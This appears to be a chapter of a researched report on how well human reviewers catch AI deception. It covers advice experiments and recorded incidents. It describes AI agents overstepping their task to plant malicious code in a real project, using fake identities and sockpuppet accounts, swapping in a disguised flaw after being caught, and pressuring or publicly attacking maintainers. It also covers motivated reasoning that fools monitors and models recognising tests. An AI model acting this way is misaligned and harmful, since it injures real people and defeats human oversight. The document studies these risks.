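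They suggest making a hostile oracle likely enough that a player who always obeys will do worse than one who never listens. Suppose a player wins 50% of her games alone, 90% if she always obeys a friendly oracle, and 10% if she always obeys a hostile one. If 40% of oracles are friendly, she would win 42% of games by always obeying (0.4 × 90% + 0.6 × 10%). If she wins 58%, she must be telling good advice from bad at least some of the time. She could also choose a move before hearing the advice, then keep it or switch to one the oracle suggests, to show when the advice changes her mind.

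The hostile oracle's task is difficult because an obviously bad move would give it away. It has to steer the game towards a position in which a bad move looks good to a human player. This requires predicting how people misjudge positions, in addition to playing chess. If the oracle recommends strong moves at first to win the player's trust, she may reach a position so good that she can finish the game without its help.

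The friendly oracle may also struggle to persuade a weaker player, because the best move may look strange to her and a hostile oracle could give her the same reassurances. The friendly oracle might have to recommend a weaker move that she can understand. Similarly, a mediator who approves only answers she understands would give up some of the benefit of a system more capable than she is, even if the system is honest.

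Chess would also let researchers measure how these problems change as the skill gap grows, since they can vary the oracle's computing power. But a chess player discovers during the game whether the advice was bad and can stop listening, whereas the harm from a bad script or legal letter may appear much later.

### Honest mistakes and lies compared

The most direct test would show the same people honest mistakes and lies on equally difficult questions and compare how many of each they catch. A brief search found no such experiment.

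Comparing rates from different studies does not solve this, because the tasks differed. Kaufman and Murali's programmers approved 51% of assertions that contained accidental mistakes, and quiz takers gave the wrong answer to about 45% of the questions on which Claude misled them. The lower rate does not necessarily mean the lies were easier to catch. Programmers had to follow the logic of a function with no adviser arguing about it, while quiz takers might already have known the answer.

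An earlier experiment gave the same people both true and false advice from an AI. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 1,192 people to judge whether news headlines and trivia statements were true, then let them revise their judgement after seeing a verdict from GPT-3, an older language model. About half of the verdicts were false, and some participants also saw an explanation for each verdict. False verdicts were more persuasive with explanations than without, and people found the false explanations more persuasive than the honest ones. They found explanations less credible when these did not logically support the verdict.

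The study produced all its false explanations by asking the model to justify a given verdict, so it compares deceptive explanations with honest ones, not with accidental errors. At least one of its labels also seems to be reversed. The published examples class the statement that an aircraft's black box is black as true and the explanation that it is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. One such item would not undo the result, but it is a reason for caution about the gap between honest and deceptive explanations.

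The human advisers in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* provide the closest thing to a direct comparison of lies and sincere mistakes. Each had answered the questions before receiving a side to argue, so some defended a false answer they believed and others defended one they had rejected. In the last conversation, advisers won 43% of the time with a false answer they had chosen themselves and 26% of the time with one they had rejected. At first sight, this suggests that people resist lies better than sincere mistakes.

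The results for true answers make that explanation doubtful. If sincerity helped, advisers should have won more often with true answers they believed, but they won 56% of the time with those and 74% with true answers they had rejected. Advisers who had first answered the question wrongly did about 17 or 18 percentage points better, whether they argued for the true answer or a false one. Perhaps listeners were easier to persuade on questions that advisers got wrong. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and it divides only 123 conversations into four groups.

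Carro and colleagues looked for a similar difference in AI advisers. They counted a model as believing an answer if it kept giving that answer when they repeated and reworded the question. Models won more often when they defended answers they believed. But the judge was another language model, which may have favoured the same answers before reading any arguments. A separate AI rated the models' arguments as better written overall when they went against the models' beliefs, so if insincerity made the models less persuasive, worse writing was not the reason.

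Even if listeners resist a lie better than an honest mistake, they may not recognise it as a lie. After the first experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser had made errors and how likely it was that someone had told it to mislead them. The AI that had been wrong in all four opening conversations averaged 5.7 out of 7 for errors and 5.9 for being told to mislead. Participants noticed that the advice was bad but could not tell whether the cause was ignorance or intent.

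In all these studies, the experimenters also chose when the advisers had to lie. A real strategic answerer could choose for itself, and would save its lies for questions on which the person was unsure. Using the conversations in which participants started with the right answer, the researchers estimate that an AI talks people out of it 60% of the time when they are 90% confident, and 82% of the time when they are 50% confident.

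## Recorded cases of AI systems deceiving or pressing the people who check them

In July 2026, an AI agent lied to a software maintainer during a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or given it a false answer to defend. Because AISI logged everything the agent did, the institute's *Incident Report* gives an unusually full account of an AI trying to get something past a human check.

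### The attempt on myNetwork

AISI asked seven models to break into simulated company networks, to test how well they could hack. It ran the exercise 122 times. It gave the agents internet access to fetch tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour. In ten of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations outside the exercise. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

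In the most serious run, a Mythos 5 agent wrongly concluded that it could reach its target through myNetwork, an unrelated open-source program that scans computer networks. Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, but a maintainer decides whether to accept it. The agent opened an account under a false name and proposed what looked like a bug fix but contained hidden malicious code.

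The first person to object was a bystander, Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to improve his CV. He found the hidden code and posted a warning on the project's page. The agent replied that the change was harmless. It then opened a second account, posing as an engineer in Germany, to agree with the first and press the maintainer to accept the change.

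Demir told Reuters, in an interview that Carrier Management (2026) republished, that these replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He did not know he was arguing with an AI, and assumed the other side was human because it was clearly lying to him. He ran the code in an isolated environment, asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to help him assess it, and stood by his warning. The maintainer then rejected the change for security reasons.

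The checkpoint worked, but by the time the maintainer decided, Demir, a stranger, had already pointed out the malicious code in public. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, and nothing on record shows whether an ordinary review would have found the code without that warning. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

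Running the code to check it was also risky. According to Socket's *UK Cyber Test*, Demir's test briefly let the agent run commands inside his isolated environment, though the agent did not escape or obtain any passwords. A programmer who ran the same code on his own computer to check it would have given the agent access to that computer.

The agent also tried to reach the maintainer through five file transfers from invented senders. Two had malicious contents, and the agent used the other three to urge him to accept the change. AISI could not determine whether the recipients opened any of them.

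### How the agent responded to being caught

The agent's behaviour after Demir's warning is the best evidence that this was a strategic answer, because it changed the flaw in response to its discovery. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* reports that the agent altered the code and claimed that the malicious part was an accidental leftover from private testing. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that it had quietly replaced the flaw with a new variant.

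The excuse was also plausible, since maintainers often see accidental leftovers. A maintainer who accepted the apology might have read the second version less carefully than the first.

Neither Demir nor the maintainer found out where the code came from. On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of their test systems, looked through the agent's activity and found the proposed change. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Demir learned that he had been arguing with an AI only when AISI contacted him. If nobody had been monitoring the system, the project's page would have shown only another failed attack by an unknown hacker.

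### Whether the agent knew that its targets were real

AISI's technical report, quoted by the programmer and blogger Simon Willison, says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people. At one point the model reasoned that the website it was using was probably genuine, but it still treated the maintainer as a character in the exercise.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much this belief mattered. They reconstructed the run in a simulation with no internet access and stopped it just before the agent submitted the malicious code. An agent on a long task periodically replaces its history with a summary and works from that. The researchers inserted up to 16 pieces of information into the summary, all indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then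 either let the model continue or asked it whether the attack would do harm.

With about four of the 16 additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently continued in situations where, if asked, they said that continuing would cause harm.

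A mediator who asked the system about its plans would therefore have received a correct answer that did not predict what it was about to do. Reading its reasoning might not have helped much either. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human programmers' projects contain one too. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument like this one. Every one they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and warn that it can reassure whoever monitors the model. In an earlier incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged the model's behaviour, because the model's invalid reasoning justified it.

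Anthropic's replays suggest that the timing of a warning matters. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), when the model's notes contained an explicit warning before the attack, the model started the attack in 13% of replays rather than 83%. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the researchers inserted clear evidence that the developers were real. This would explain why the additions in AISI's experiment had so little effect, since they came when the malicious code was ready to submit. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0–13% of Anthropic's replays, so most of the problem may be specific to this model.

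Anthropic described the false identities as a severe form of dishonesty that it had not seen in its internal evaluations, but said that the model had remained focused on its assigned task. The theoretical argument about oracles assumed a system with its own preferences, but in this case an assigned goal was enough to lead the agent to deceive people when it needed a person's approval to reach that goal.

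### A Fedora maintainer who gave way

Two months earlier, another maintainer had accepted an incorrect fix to Anaconda, the program that installs the Linux distribution Fedora, from what appeared to be an AI agent. The maintainer objected at first, but the agent replied with AI-generated justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix", according to Fedora developer Adam Williamson, who described the case on the project's mailing list in May 2026.

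*AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026) describes an agent that claimed to be repairing a fault that made installation fail. Its code, however, preserved a start-up option that seemed unrelated to the fault. The maintainer could see both the code and the claim, and evidently had doubts, but could not see that the same account had been behaving strangely across the whole project.

Williamson went through the account's history and found that it had assigned itself dozens of bugs it had no power to fix. It had closed others with comments that sounded plausible but were wrong or just repeated the original complaint. Fedora's developers then removed the account's privileges and began warning other projects.

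The account's owner had been involved with Fedora since at least 2016, so the account had a genuine record. He told Williamson that someone had stolen his login details and that he was not responsible for the AI. Williamson doubted later messages in the owner's name because they did not read like his old ones. It remains unclear who ran the agent and what they had told it to do.

This may have been entirely honest error. Williamson had found nothing that looked outright malicious, and the agent may have defended all its fixes this way. Either way, the maintainer gave in. In the trials on political persuasion, the persuaders who made the most claims changed the most minds, and an agent can write a tenth reply as easily as the first, while a maintainer has to find time to read all ten. Williamson asked the account's owner either to have a knowledgeable person review such explanations or to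 label them as AI-generated and possibly wrong.

### The matplotlib dispute

AI systems can also press reviewers after a refusal. In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used graphing library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer who knew the contributor was an AI, rejected the change because the project expected a human to understand and answer for each contribution, and had set aside that task for newcomers. The agent responded with a blog post that attacked him by name and accused him of prejudice.

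LWN, a free-software news site, wrote in *Leading items* that an AI bot flaming a maintainer had seemed too far-fetched to predict for 2026. The maintainer, Shambaugh, said the agent had searched for information about him and built a story about his motives. He did not change his decision, and he made the attack more widely known by writing about it.

It is unclear how much a human directed the attack. Someone who claimed to run the agent later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the post or read it before it appeared, though they had an obvious reason to play down their part. This person had given the agent a written personality, with instructions to hold strong opinions and not back down. If their account is true, no human chose Shambaugh as a target, but those instructions made a quarrel more likely.

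Shambaugh's case shows that refusing a change can harm the mediator. A volunteer who expects to be attacked in public for refusing may find it easier to accept the next doubtful change, especially if it looks harmless. The agent did not try to deceive Shambaugh, so we can't use the case to judge how well he detects deception.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

The human deceiver behind the backdoor in XZ Utils, a set of compression tools found on most Linux systems, worked much more slowly than any of these agents. From 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan sent helpful contributions, while other accounts pressed the overworked maintainer to share control. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and, in early 2024, released versions that contained a hidden way into other people's computers. No reviewer caught it. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking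 about half a second longer than usual and using too much processing power, and traced the cause to XZ Utils.

The AISI agent had a new account, no history and at most four days, so maintainers had good reason to look closely at its code. Jia Tan had earned trust through more than two years of useful work, and by the end was the one approving changes. An AI agent could in principle do the same with many projects at once, because it loses little by waiting. In both cases, unusual activity on a running machine led to the source of the attack, although human readers had already stopped the AISI agent's code.

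### How often models do this in tests

AISI's exercise gives a rough estimate of how often agents go beyond their task. Mythos 5 did so in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). The other five models did not do so in any of their combined 44 runs. Their average rate could still be nearly 7%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases in 44 runs.

These figures overstate how often agents tried to deceive a mediator. AISI traced most of the 19 actions to a single line of activity by one agent, and some of the others did not require anyone's approval. In four runs, for instance, Mythos 5 agents only made their own hacking tools reachable from the internet.

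Järviniemi and colleagues then looked for similar behaviour in 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking challenge with a clearly stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers measured how often the model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge, such as the maintainer of an open-source program. They also recorded the main reasons models gave for not doing so.

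| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
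| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the rates. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but GPT-5.5 held back mainly because it expected the attack to be difficult, so its rate might be higher where an attack is easy. Opus 4.8 often ran out of room to continue, so its rate could have been higher in longer tests.

Again, the rates do not measure deception, because some models invented an identity or tried to influence a human reviewer along the way, while others delivered the code without doing either. The scenarios also resemble the situation that had already gone wrong, so they are useful for comparing models but a poor guide to how models behave on average.

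The models' suspicions make the results harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was receiving were fabricated. If it attacked because it thought nobody was there, the 32% rate could be higher than the rate at which it would attack real people. However, Mythos 5 had also told itself that a real maintainer was simulated, so the researchers advise evaluators not to dismiss bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought the situation was fake.

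The low rates, by contrast, may understate how often the models misbehave when they do not suspect a test. Recent Anthropic models were much more likely than Mythos 5 to suspect that they were in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they respect the limits people set for them. The drop from 60% to almost nothing could therefore reflect better behaviour, better recognition of tests, or both.

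### Ordinary use

None of these rates applies to a tenant asking a chatbot about her lease. The models in the AISI exercise had their safety filters switched off and were given a task that required an attack. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, although some agents went outside the exercise even when they had what they needed to solve it properly. AISI found no clear sign of similar activity outside testing.

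The Fedora and matplotlib cases happened in ordinary use, but they don't show how often such behavior occurs, because nobody knows how many AI agents propose changes to open-source programs without lying to or pressing anyone. The role of the person behind the agent is also disputed or unknown in both cases.

Tests before release can also miss concerning behaviour. Anthropic gave its model Mythos Preview a 24-hour alignment review before letting staff use it more widely as an agent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on a live network are difficult to reproduce in a day, so a clean result from a short test is weak evidence of what a model will do over several days of work. This is a reason to keep monitoring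 models after release.

After four incidents in which Claude models reached real systems during hacking evaluations, Anthropic scanned past transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The only serious incidents it found were the same four. This is reassuring about attacks over the internet during tests, but such a scan would not detect a model misleading a user in an ordinary conversation. AISI has also scanned about 40,000 of its own past transcripts.

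### What the records leave out

The record includes only cases that somebody noticed. If the maintainer of myNetwork had accepted the change and nobody had noticed the malicious code, there would be no story about Demir. In AISI's case, the log of the run would still have existed, but most mediators have no log of what their AI was trying to do.

This can make human review look much better than it is. Suppose AI agents make 100 attempts to get something harmful past a mediator. She stops 20 and approves 80, and people later discover the harm in only 5 of those 80. The public record then contains 25 cases, and she stopped 80% of them, although she stopped only 20% of all the attempts. If the 5 discovered failures are too embarrassing to publish, the record contains only successes.

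The record also leaves out successful refusals. Maintainers often reject doubtful contributions without investigating who or what sent them, and these quick rejections go unreported. We don't know how many failures or refusals are missing, so we can't correct the record by assuming that it leaves out only failures.

The people who publish cases have their own reasons for choosing them. A safety institute looks for alarming behaviour and has a duty to disclose it, while a company selling a product may prefer not to disclose it. Journalists favour conflicts between a machine and a named person. The number of cases also depends somewhat arbitrarily on how they are counted. The AI Incident Database lists the whole AISI episode as one incident, *Incident 1633*, though it involved ten runs and 19 actions.

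The bias is smallest where someone reads the complete log of every run, as AISI did with its 122 runs. That reader can count the failed attempts, the successful ones and the runs with no attempt. But the reader still has to recognise deception in the transcript, and may find the model's reasons for its actions convincing too.
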